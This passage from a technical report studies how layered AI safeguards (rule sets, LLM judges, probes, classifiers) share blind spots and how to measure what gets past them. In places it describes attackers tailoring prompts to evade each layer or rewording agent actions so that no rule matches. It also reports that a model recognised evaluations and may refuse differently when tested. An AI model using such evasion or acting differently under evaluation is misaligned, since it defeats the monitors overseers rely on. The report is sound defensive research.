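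Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested both kinds of combination on the same 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. (This is a different Yang from the one who studied rare events.) Of these actions, 560 were labeled as ones a safeguard should block. One layer was a set of 174 rules that each look for a pattern in the action's text. The other four layers were judges, comprising three Claude models of different sizes and one model recorded as GPT-5.5.

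The rule layer missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would be expected to miss 1.4% of the actions, close to the 1.3% (7 of 560) that both did miss. Two judges that each missed 10.5% had 5.2% (29 actions) in common, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses was r = 0.43.

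To compare stacks of different sizes, Yang calculates the number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would produce the observed joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. Two independent layers have an n of 2. Complete overlap gives an n of 1 if the miss rates are equal and somewhat more if they differ. For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or 1.3, so the second judge added about as much as a third of an independent layer. For the rule layer and the judge, n is 2.06, so the share of content that both missed was slightly below the product of their miss rates.

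The judges and the rule layer could also escalate an action to a human instead of allowing or blocking it. Yang reports the results both ways:

| Stack | Escalation counts as a miss | Escalation counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.21 to 1.57 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.79 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.80 to 2.13 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2.77 | 2.25 |

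Four judges were equivalent to fewer independent layers than one judge combined with a set of text patterns. The figures in the last row are imprecise because only two actions got past all five layers.

How escalations are counted can change which stack looks best. If they count as misses, 19 harmful actions got past all four judges, compared with 7 to 14 for the rule layer plus a single judge. If they count as catches, 5 got past the four judges, fewer than for the rule layer plus any one of the three Claude judges. Most of the difference comes from GPT-5.5, which escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. Yang found that five of the study's conclusions depended on this choice. The right choice depends on whether someone reviews the escalated actions and decides well, and the study had no human reviewers.

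A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to what it added to the stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting escalations as misses, but caught nothing that had got past any three of the judges. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions but caught a few that three judges had let through.

Using judges from different companies didn't help much. Yang added a DeepSeek model as a fifth judge, and its pairings with the other four were equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as a pair of Claude models. This fits the difficulty models, in which the method is what matters, because all the judges were general chat models reading the same text. But Yang couldn't determine how much of the overlap came from hard items. Estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other layers Yang used to measure difficulty and how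 escalations were counted.

### How far Yang's result extends

The result for the rule layer is less certain than the one for the judges. With 7 joint misses in 560, the 95% interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be nearly twice the product of the separate miss rates. Yang also tested whether the rule layer and the judges were close enough to independent, using a margin fixed before collecting most of the judges' verdicts. None of the four pairs passed. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with a judge's miss doing anything from cutting the odds of a rule miss to a third to raising them tenfold. Yang concludes that the study detected no dependence but did not establish independence.

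The test items may also have favoured the rules, because all three sets of actions came from the project that produced the rule layer. The project's developers had tuned the rules on one set and patched them after seeing failures on another, and the rules missed only about 6% of harmful actions in each. On the third set, mostly about cloud services and software infrastructure, the rules missed 52.9%. Even if two layers are independent, one that misses half of harmful content lets through about half of what the other layer misses, so low dependence is useful only when the layer also catches a reasonable share of harmful content.

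Yang then tried risky computer commands that another research team had collected. The rules missed 77% of them, and the judges missed 60% to 73%. On a scale where 0 means the layers' misses overlap completely and 1 means they are independent, pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 in the main test. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Mixing methods still helped, but multiplying the two layers' miss rates would have underestimated how often both missed the same command, for both kinds of pair.

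The pattern held when the judges changed. When Yang repeated the test with fixed model versions, the middle-sized Claude judge missed 21 harmful actions, compared with 95 for the newer version in the main test. With escalations counted as misses, pairs of judges were still worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule layer with a judge was still worth about 2. Dependence between layers may therefore be more stable than miss rates, at least on the same set of items.

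Nobody in the study was trying to get past the layers. An attacker who knows the rules can word an action so that no rule matches it, then look for a version that the judge also allows. Yang warns that a value near 2 gives no assurance against someone who looks for items both layers miss.

### Three meanings of correlated failure

Safeguards that face attackers are harder to study. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that people call correlated failure:

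- Whether the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the attacker prepares a separate prompt for each one.
- Whether two safeguards miss the same prompt, which is the quantity in the formula for two layers.
- How often an attacker succeeds against the assembled stack.

The share of requests that can get past each of two safeguards separately can differ widely from the share that can get past both together. An attacker may get a request past each safeguard with a different prompt, each of which the other safeguard would have caught. The request then counts as vulnerable in both tests, although neither prompt would get past the pair.

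Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training. They ran an automated attack on each safeguard separately, three times, using 100 harmful requests. One safeguard, a guard model that classifies prompts and responses, stopped all but 3% of the attacks. Pairwise correlations among the other six ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. From those figures alone, one would probably conclude that the safeguards shared serious weaknesses.

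But the team also ran the same attack repeatedly on the model with no safeguard. The correlation between two of these runs averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. No pair of safeguards had a correlation more than 0.03 above that average, and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide. The results for two different safeguards were thus about as correlated as those for two runs of the attack on the unprotected model.

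The likely reason is that Vicuna complies readily with some requests and not others, whichever safeguards surround it. The difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the correlation between safeguards by one statistical method and 83% by another. Shared misses weaken a stack whatever their cause, so the safeguards still can't be treated as independent, but a developer can't use the experiment to choose which ones to combine. A second attack method led to the same conclusion. On Llama-2, which refuses more often, attacks succeeded too rarely for a useful comparison.

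The guard model's correlations with the others were far lower, between 0.01 and 0.11, but that doesn't show that it missed different requests. The guard model missed 3% of requests and one of the filters missed 72%. With those miss rates, the highest possible correlation is 0.11, which is the value this pair had. Nearly every request that got past the guard model also got past that filter.

Testing safeguards on identical prompts can also be misleading. On 800 shared prompts, the results of two of the safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on Vicuna's answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed noticed this because they had also scored the unprotected model on the same prompts, and they recommend that other testers do the same.

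### What happened when the layers were assembled

Because the guard model stopped almost everything, the team also attacked a stack of the other six safeguards. The best of the six let through 65% of attacks on its own. If the six missed attacks independently, multiplying their miss rates would give a rate of about 14% for the stack. When each safeguard was attacked separately, 47% of requests succeeded against all six. The assembled stack let through 57%.

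Multiplying causes the large error, but even the count of shared failures was too optimistic. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between the layers, some of which change the prompt or response that later layers see. Chance variation in the attacks probably also contributed, because a request counts towards the 47% only if six separate attacks on it all succeeded. Even on the unprotected model, two attacks that each succeeded 74% of the time, with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67% of requests.

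Interactions between safeguards are easier to see in the results for harmless prompts, which involved no attack. Of 100 such prompts, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested alone. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself.

The results also depend on the attacker. The guard model let through 3% of attacks by the first method and 19% by the second, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts. A developer who used only the first method would have measured dependence in a stack where the guard model almost never fails.

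### Probes and separate classifiers

A comparison of Anthropic's classifiers provides some evidence that different mechanisms miss different content. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared a linear probe on the main model's activations with two separate classifiers that read the text. They used about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each pair of classifiers, they calculated a rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two order the exchanges from least to most suspicious.

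The probe agreed less with the better text classifier than the two text classifiers agreed with each other, although all three had learned from similar data. Averaging the scores of the probe and that classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers improved results only modestly, despite costing more to run. Anthropic later used a probe and a text classifier together in its production system.

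This fits Yang's result for rules and judges and the prediction of Littlewood and Miller. It is weaker evidence about joint misses, because a rank correlation covers all the exchanges, including the many that every classifier catches easily. Two classifiers could rank most exchanges differently and still give low scores to the same few. The team also chose the best weights for each combination on the same exchanges used for the comparison, which makes all the combinations look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. However, equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the text classifier.

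Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack also included two probes, and neither blocked any of the attacks that the team had tailored to it on Vicuna. The two studies are compatible, because a probe may detect signals that a text classifier misses in attacks aimed at other safeguards, and still fail against an attacker who can test prompts on the probe itself.

### Measuring dependence in a given stack

A developer can largely determine whether its own layers miss the same content by recording every layer's verdict on the same harmful items. Ordinary logs don't contain all these verdicts, because a stack usually stops at the first block and a cascade never sends cleared items to the second stage. The developer has to use a test environment where the remaining layers still run after one has reached a verdict. For example, if an input classifier blocks a prompt, the model still has to write a response so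 that the output classifier has something to examine.

With four layers, each item has one of 16 patterns of catches and misses. The share that all four miss is the joint miss rate, and the other patterns show what each layer contributes. If a layer is the only one to catch 12 of 1,000 items, removing it would raise the joint miss rate by 1.2 percentage points. Removing a layer that is never the only one to catch an item wouldn't change the joint miss rate for these items, even if that layer's own miss rate is low.

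Such a log should keep escalations separate from blocks and record which model version produced each verdict. In 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to the largest Claude judge, an older version than the one requested answered. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was the model name recorded with each call. The log should also include results from the model with no filters, so that a response that would have been harmless anyway doesn't count as a catch.

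Detecting strong dependence takes far fewer items than confirming independence. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of harmful items. If r is 0.3, a test of 1,000 items has about an 81% chance of producing at least two joint misses. If the layers are independent, the chance is below 0.5%, so two joint misses would be strong evidence against multiplying the layers' miss rates. Finding none would not show that multiplying is right, because confirming the predicted joint rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 items without a joint miss, as would any other claim at that level.

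The developer also has to test the assembled stack, where each layer receives what the previous one passes on. Testers should attack the whole system. If the stack lets through more than the log predicts, either the layers affect one another or the testers have found items unlike those in the log. The developer should use the result for the assembled stack, and add the testers' successful attempts to the log to find out which layers came closest to catching them.

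## Whether test data and labels match live traffic

Running every layer on the same items gives a joint miss rate for those items. To apply that rate to live traffic, a developer has to assume that real users' harmful requests resemble the test items, and that people or models labelled those items correctly. Counting, simulation, extrapolation and red-teaming all depend on both assumptions.

### When the test and the traffic differ

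A clean test is evidence about different traffic only if the tester assumes some link between the two, as Kaur points out. One such link is a limit on how badly the test underrepresents any kind of content. Suppose that the filter handles each kind equally well in the test and in live traffic, and that no kind is more than w times as common in live harmful traffic as in the test. Then

miss rate in live traffic ≤ w × miss rate in the test

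If a classifier misses none of 3,000 harmful test items, the 95% upper bound on its false-negative rate is about 0.1%. The bound for live traffic is w times as high, where w is the largest ratio of any content type's share of harmful live traffic to its share of the test set. The live bound is therefore 1% if w is 10, and 10% if w is 100. If live traffic contains a kind of harmful content that the test lacks entirely, w is infinite and the test gives no upper bound for live traffic.

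Developers rarely know w, but they can check whether a test resembles their traffic. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 when measured by shared words and 0.19 when measured by a neural network's representation of their meaning. The similarity between benchmark prompts and real queries was about 0.06 by either measure.

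This gap is unsurprising, because the benchmarks consist of harmful requests and most real queries are harmless. A miss rate depends only on harmful traffic, and Kaur makes no claim about how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. A benchmark could closely resemble real attacks even if it differs greatly from ordinary use. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

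More worryingly, Kaur also found that the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the ordinary queries. If both closely resembled real attack traffic, they should also resemble each other, so at least one probably doesn't closely resemble real attacks. The choice of test set can greatly change the measured miss rate. Yang's rule layer missed 13% of harmful actions in the main test and 77% of the risky commands that another team had collected.

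### Tests built from earlier failures

Developers often build test sets from items that an earlier system got wrong. OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 models on difficult production conversations in which its existing models weren't giving ideal responses, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

Such a set also distorts comparisons between old and new systems. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful items, and a developer tests both on the items the old filter missed. The old filter misses 100% of this set by construction. The new one misses 10% if the two filters' misses are independent, or 37% if the misses have a correlation of 0.3. Either result makes the new filter look much better, although both filters have the same false-negative rate.

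OpenAI's jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra has a milder version of this problem. Attacker models wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says that the earlier models' lower refusal rates are therefore expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate Astra's training data. This checks whether Astra also resists attacks it wasn't trained on, but the older models are still at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would use new prompts, or equal numbers of prompts written against each model.

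A model's refusals may also change when the model recognises a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to decide whether records of its own work came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 99% to 100% of the records from conventional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. The giveaways were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions. A separate classifier that reads only the text doesn't recognise tests in this way, so the problem mainly affects the model's own refusals.

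### Reviewing a sample by classifier score

Looking for misses in live traffic avoids these problems, but random review is very slow. If 1 passed item in 100,000 is harmful, reviewers need to read about 300,000 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, they would need to find about 100 misses, which means reading about 10 million items.

Reviewers can find misses faster by concentrating on items that a classifier considers suspicious. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does this. Each day, the company draws a sample of the content that users saw. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

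viewsᵃ × (scoreᵇ + ε)

The score comes from a safety classifier, and a and b control how much views and scores affect selection. ε is a small positive number that gives even the least suspicious items some chance of selection. A language model then labels the sample.

This sample contains far too many suspicious items to represent the traffic, so the analyst weights each sampled item by 1 divided by the probability that it was selected. An item with a 1 in 200 chance of selection stands for 200 items. The score affects only which items reviewers look at and is never used as a label. If the classifier gets worse, the estimate should become less precise but remain right on average.

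The table of a million exchanges from the start of the report shows how this works for a filter. Of the 998,910 passed exchanges, 10 were harmful. Suppose that 8 of those are among the 10,000 passed exchanges with the highest scores, and that reviewers read 5,000 exchanges from each group:

| Score | Passed exchanges | Misses among them | Reviewed | Misses found, on average | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
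| High | 10,000 | 8 | 5,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Low | 988,910 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 198 |

Reviewers find about 4 misses on average, compared with 0.1 in a random sample of 10,000. In about 99% of reviews, they find none in the low-score group, and the estimate averages 8 misses. In the other 1%, they find one there, which adds 198 to the estimate. The estimate is therefore right on average but somewhat low in most reviews.

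Sampling by score increases the number of misses found much more than it lowers the upper bound. Finding no misses among 5,000 low-score exchanges is still compatible with about 590 misses in the whole group. The method therefore works well for borderline misses but badly for harmful content that the classifier scores as clearly safe. Using scores from a different classifier helps if it and the filter under test tend to miss different content.

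Very uneven weights also make the sample less informative. Dobi and colleagues monitor this with an effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, the 10,000 reviewed exchanges have an effective sample size of about 5,100 for any property unrelated to the score. When violations are rare, finding more of them can more than offset this loss. In a simulation, sampling by views and score gave narrower intervals than sampling by views alone.

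Pinterest has run the system daily for over a year. Dobi and colleagues found that the estimated prevalence of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a fall in reports is poor evidence of a fall in missed violations. They don't publish absolute rates for sensitive policies.

Pinterest measures something close to a view-weighted false omission rate, because its sample consists of content that reached users. Converting this to a miss rate also requires the amount of harmful content that the filters caught. Content that a filter blocked immediately has no views, so the analyst has to count items instead or guess how many people would have seen the blocked content.

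### Auditing what the filter discarded

Lawyers have a similar problem when they use software to search a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. To check what the search missed, they read a random sample of the discarded documents. They call this an elusion test, and the share of discarded documents that are relevant is the elusion rate. The items a content filter passes correspond to the discarded documents, and its false omission rate corresponds to the elusion rate.

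Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 documents are relevant. The software selects 10,000 documents, 4,500 of them relevant, and discards the other 90,000, including 500 relevant ones. A sample of 3,000 discarded documents would contain about 17 relevant ones, which gives an estimated recall of 90%, with a 95% interval from about 85% to 94%. The test works because relevant documents are fairly common, whereas a sample of 3,000 passed exchanges from the earlier table would contain 0.03 harmful ones on average.

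A developer could still use the test where harmful content is more concentrated, such as among accounts with several earlier blocks. If 1 in 100 passed exchanges from those accounts were harmful, reviewers would need to read only about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one. The result would apply only to those accounts, which exclude careful attackers who have never triggered a block.

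In a cascade, the developer can also run the compute-heavy second stage on a random sample of the traffic that the first stage cleared. People only need to review what the second stage flags, so the sample can be large. This finds first-stage misses that the second stage catches, but not those that get past both stages.

### Estimating misses from overlapping detections

Capture-recapture can estimate how much harmful content two detection channels both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and check how many of the next catch have marks.

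Suppose that a filter finds 80 harmful items in a week and account reviewers find 50, with 40 items on both lists. The reviewers found 40 of the filter's 80, or half. If they also found half of everything else, their 50 items are half of the total:

estimated total = 80 × 50 / 40 = 100

Together, the two channels found 90 different items (80 + 50 − 40), so an estimated 10 got past both. With counts this small, chance alone could put that estimate anywhere from about 0 to 20.

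The method assumes that reviewers are equally likely to find a harmful item whether or not the filter caught it. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If the week's traffic also contained 50 harmful items in a code that neither channel could recognise, the three counts would not change, and the estimate would still be 10 when the true figure was 60. The estimate is too high when the channels specialise in different content. If the lists had only 20 items in common, the estimated total would be 200, even if the overlap was small because the reviewers mostly looked at accounts that the filter handled badly.

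With a third channel, the analyst can estimate some of the dependence between pairs. But the analyst can count only seven of the eight possible combinations of catches and misses, because nobody has a list of the harmful items that all three channels missed. Estimating the eighth requires an assumption about how the channels fail together, such as independence. A labelled test set can measure this dependence, because the tester knows which items are harmful whether or not any layer catches them. However, the test set may not resemble the real traffic that capture-recapture uses.

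### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has tried to get realistic test data by reusing past conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last response from each, had the new model write a replacement, and used an automated grader to look for policy violations. This method produced the harassment forecast mentioned at the start of the report, 8.6 violations per 100,000 turns.

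The simulation predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall as with GPT-5.5. Sexual content rose from 50 to 70 per 100,000 turns, and bad responses about mental health fell from 30 to 20. OpenAI called these the only significant changes, using a test with a 10% chance of flagging a category that hadn't changed. OpenAI didn't correct for testing several categories. If there were nine, as in its earlier study of disallowed content, the test would produce about one significant result by chance.

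To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and compared the results with what GPT-5.5 had written. The median error was a factor of 1.2, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically come out as about 12 or 8.3. Because the test used a model that OpenAI had already released, it doesn't measure the error in forecasts for a new model, whose users may behave differently. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation.

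Forecasts for earlier releases were less accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In the worst miss that Williams and colleagues describe for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the model would use a browser as a calculator and claim it had searched the web 1.7 times per 100,000 turns. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the prediction.

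Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, such as tools that behaved differently. Changes in what users wrote mattered less. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation of the software, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is fairly good evidence that ordinary traffic doesn't change much from one release to the next.

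For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests on deliberately difficult prompts. But across all 20 types tracked for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the rates would not change.

These rates cover what the model writes before external filters act, so they don't measure what gets past the whole stack. A developer could account for its output filters by running them on the harmful responses. At 8.6 per 100,000, a simulation of a million turns would yield 86 harassing responses. If the filters missed 6 of them, their miss rate would be about 7%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 15%. This would measure the miss rate on realistic content, but 86 examples are too few to show that the rate is very low.

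The conversations also leave out much of the traffic in which attacks might occur. The study by Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. It used only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data, a setting that a careful attacker would probably turn off. If the old model refused a request, the attacker may have given up, leaving no later attempts to replay against the new model.

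### When the labels are wrong

A violation rate of 8.6 per 100,000 is so low that a few wrong labels could account for all of it. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. An imperfect judge flags some harmful items and some harmless ones. If r is its recall, f is its false-positive rate and p is the true prevalence, the share of items it flags is

flagged share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

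Solving for p gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

p = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a judge with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate labels the million exchanges in the earlier table, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 90 harmful exchanges and 9,999 harmless ones, or 1.0089% of the total. This uncorrected rate is about 100 times the true prevalence of 0.01%. The correction gives (1.0089% − 1%) / 0.89 = 0.01%.

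The correction works here only because the example assumes the false-positive rate is known exactly. If the developer believed the rate was 1.01% instead of 1%, the estimated prevalence would be below zero. To estimate prevalence to within half its true value, the developer would have to measure the false-positive rate to within 0.005 percentage points, which would take about 15 million harmless items with known labels. Experts could get the same precision by labelling about 154,000 exchanges without the judge.

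A more practical approach is to have experts check everything the judge flags. They would read 10,089 exchanges to find 90 harmful ones, and could also read a sample of the unflagged exchanges to find harmful ones the judge missed. Without this check, the judge's false positives would inflate the estimate even with the sample chosen by score. A judge with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 50 of the 5,000 low-score exchanges, and with a weight of 198 each, these would add almost 10,000 nonexistent misses.

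Dobi and colleagues report that their language-model judge came within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy, but high accuracy can hide this problem when violations are rare. Pinterest prefers not to apply the correction to its main figures. It monitors the judge's two error rates by sending a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and testing the judge on fresh sets of expert labels.

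Wrong labels also limit tests that contain only harmful items. If 10 of 1,000 test items labeled harmful are actually harmless, a perfect filter will let all 10 through and appear to have a miss rate of 1%. Evaluators can't use that test set to show a miss rate of 0.1% until they remove the mislabeled items. Rereading every apparent miss is a quick way to find them.

Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. Suppose a filter and a judge each miss 10% of harmful items. If their misses are independent, the judge recognises 90% of the filter's misses, and the measured miss rate is 9%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the judge recognises only 63% of the filter's misses, and the measured rate is 6.3%. Correcting for the judge's average recall would raise that to only 7%, because the judge recognises a smaller share of the filter's misses than of harmful items overall. A judge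 built on the same model as the filter is therefore a poor choice, even if it does well on a general test.

### Allowing for an imperfect judge

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a similar correction to decide whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. People label a small sample, which shows how often the judge is wrong, and the judge labels a much larger one. If the limit is L, a system exactly at the limit should have a flagged share of

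L′ = f + (r − f) × L

To pass, the system's flagged share must be below L′ by a margin that allows for chance in both samples. For a 5% risk of passing a system that is at the limit, the margin is

1.645 × √[L′(1 − L′)/N + L² × r(1 − r)/n₁ + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/n₀]

where N is the number of items that only the judge labelled, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and non-failures in the human-labelled sample.

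For example, if the limit is 5% and the judge has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, L′ is 6.4%. If people have labelled 2,000 responses, including 100 failures, and the judge has labelled another 10,000, the margin is 0.7 points. The judge must therefore flag less than 5.7% of those 10,000, which corresponds to an estimated failure rate below about 4.2%.

A tester who used only the 2,000 human labels would also need a failure rate below about 4.2%, so the 10,000 judge labels add almost nothing. If the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly, a failure rate of 4.5% would be low enough. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate those rates the "Oracle Gap". A better judge narrows the gap. If the judge's false-positive rate were 0.5%, the system would pass with a failure rate of about 4.4%. They also work out when a judge is good enough to beat human labels alone,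 so the method can help testers choose between judges.

They also compare it with prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's average on the large sample and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on the small one. Prediction-powered inference was often better at identifying safe systems in their experiments, but it doesn't show whether the judge's errors are missed failures or false alarms.

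The guarantee assumes that both samples come from the same source. If people label benchmark responses and the judge labels live traffic, the judge's error rates may differ on the two sets, and the 5% risk is no longer guaranteed. A statistical correction for bad labels still needs a representative sample.

### Judges that react to wording

A judge's error rates can also change when someone edits its instructions. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges the same records of AI agents' behaviour with differently worded safety policies. Three people checked that some of the rewrites kept the original meaning. The team also reran identical prompts to measure how often verdicts changed without any edit.

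Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the judges on the original policy. The four main judges were small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. For three of them, moving the policy's exceptions into a section at the front was the most disruptive edit. Between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts came from meaning-preserving rewrites on cases that human annotators considered clear. Half of the cases in that part of the study were ambiguous by design, compared with about a tenth of the benchmark they came from, so clear cases would probably account for a larger share of changed verdicts in the full benchmark.

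Changing the policy's meaning had a much larger effect. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. A judge should change its verdicts when the policy changes, but the miss rate then depends heavily on how the policy defines harm. Two developers with different policies can therefore report different miss rates for identical filters.

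A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was more stable. Equivalent rewrites changed no more of its verdicts than reruns did, although 31% of the verdicts they did change were on clear cases. These verdicts were on agents' actions, and the figures may differ for chat messages. But a developer who sees a measured miss rate fall from 3% to 2% should check whether anyone edited the judge's prompt between the two measurements and, if so, rerun the old test with the new prompt.

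### Estimating error rates without perfect labels

If no label is fully reliable, evaluators can sometimes estimate every judge's error rates from how often the judges agree. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter described such a method in 1980, using two tuberculosis tests as an example. Statisticians call it a latent-class method because it treats each item's true status as hidden.

The method needs two judges and two groups of items with different prevalence. Each judge has an unknown recall and an unknown false-positive rate, and each group has an unknown prevalence, which makes six unknowns. Each group provides four counts, but only three are independent because the four add up to a known total. The two groups therefore provide six independent counts, just enough to solve for the unknowns.

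For example, two judges label 10,000 exchanges from previously flagged accounts and 10,000 from a random set of accounts:

| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged accounts | 2,910 | 990 | 890 | 5,210 |
| Random accounts | 765 | 585 | 935 | 7,715 |

These counts fit exactly if judge A has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, judge B has 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, and the prevalence is 40% in the first group and 10% in the second. Swapping the labels "harmful" and "harmless" gives a second solution, but it would mean that both judges are worse than guessing. This method doesn't require knowing the true status of any exchange. Prevalence is far lower in most live traffic, so the counts there would be too small to give useful estimates without a very large sample.

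The solution assumes that each judge's error rates are the same in both groups and that the judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose that 500 of the exchanges from flagged accounts that were estimated to be harmless are actually harmful, and both judges miss them. The counts don't change, but the true prevalence in that group is 45%, and judge A's recall there is about 81% instead of 90%. The mistake would go undetected because all six observations are used to estimate the six unknowns, leaving none to test the assumptions.

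Adding judges or groups provides extra counts that can reveal some violations of the assumptions, but not harmful content that every judge treats exactly like harmless content. Language models also make poor independent judges, given how much their misses overlapped in Yang's test. Pairing a language model with a set of rules or a human reviewer would be more defensible, though the two might still not be independent.

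### Evidence that would settle the question

A shared collection of real attack traffic would help most with the mismatch between test data and live traffic. Kaur considers building one more important than enlarging existing benchmarks. The main obstacle is privacy. OpenAI acknowledges that AI companies usually can't share users' conversations with outside researchers.

Public conversations are a partial substitute. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. This is encouraging for outside audits of ordinary use, but it provides little evidence about attacks. Bounty participants could agree in advance to let a trusted institute share their prompts with approved testers. Developers could then check how closely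 those prompts resemble ones from accounts they have banned for misuse.

To check the labels, an audit would need experts to read a random sample of passed items as well as the suspicious ones, without knowing the filter's verdict. At least two experts would label each item separately, so that readers could see how often they disagreed. The audit would also have to keep the policy fixed, or report results under both a strict and a lenient version of it.

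Publishing the number of trials behind each result would be the easiest improvement. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures for advanced AI models and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the disclosures described how strongly the trials depended on one another. Kaur's reporting template asks for these details, along with the unit of each trial and the number of responses per prompt. For a filter tested on live traffic, developers should also state which traffic they excluded and how they chose the sample.
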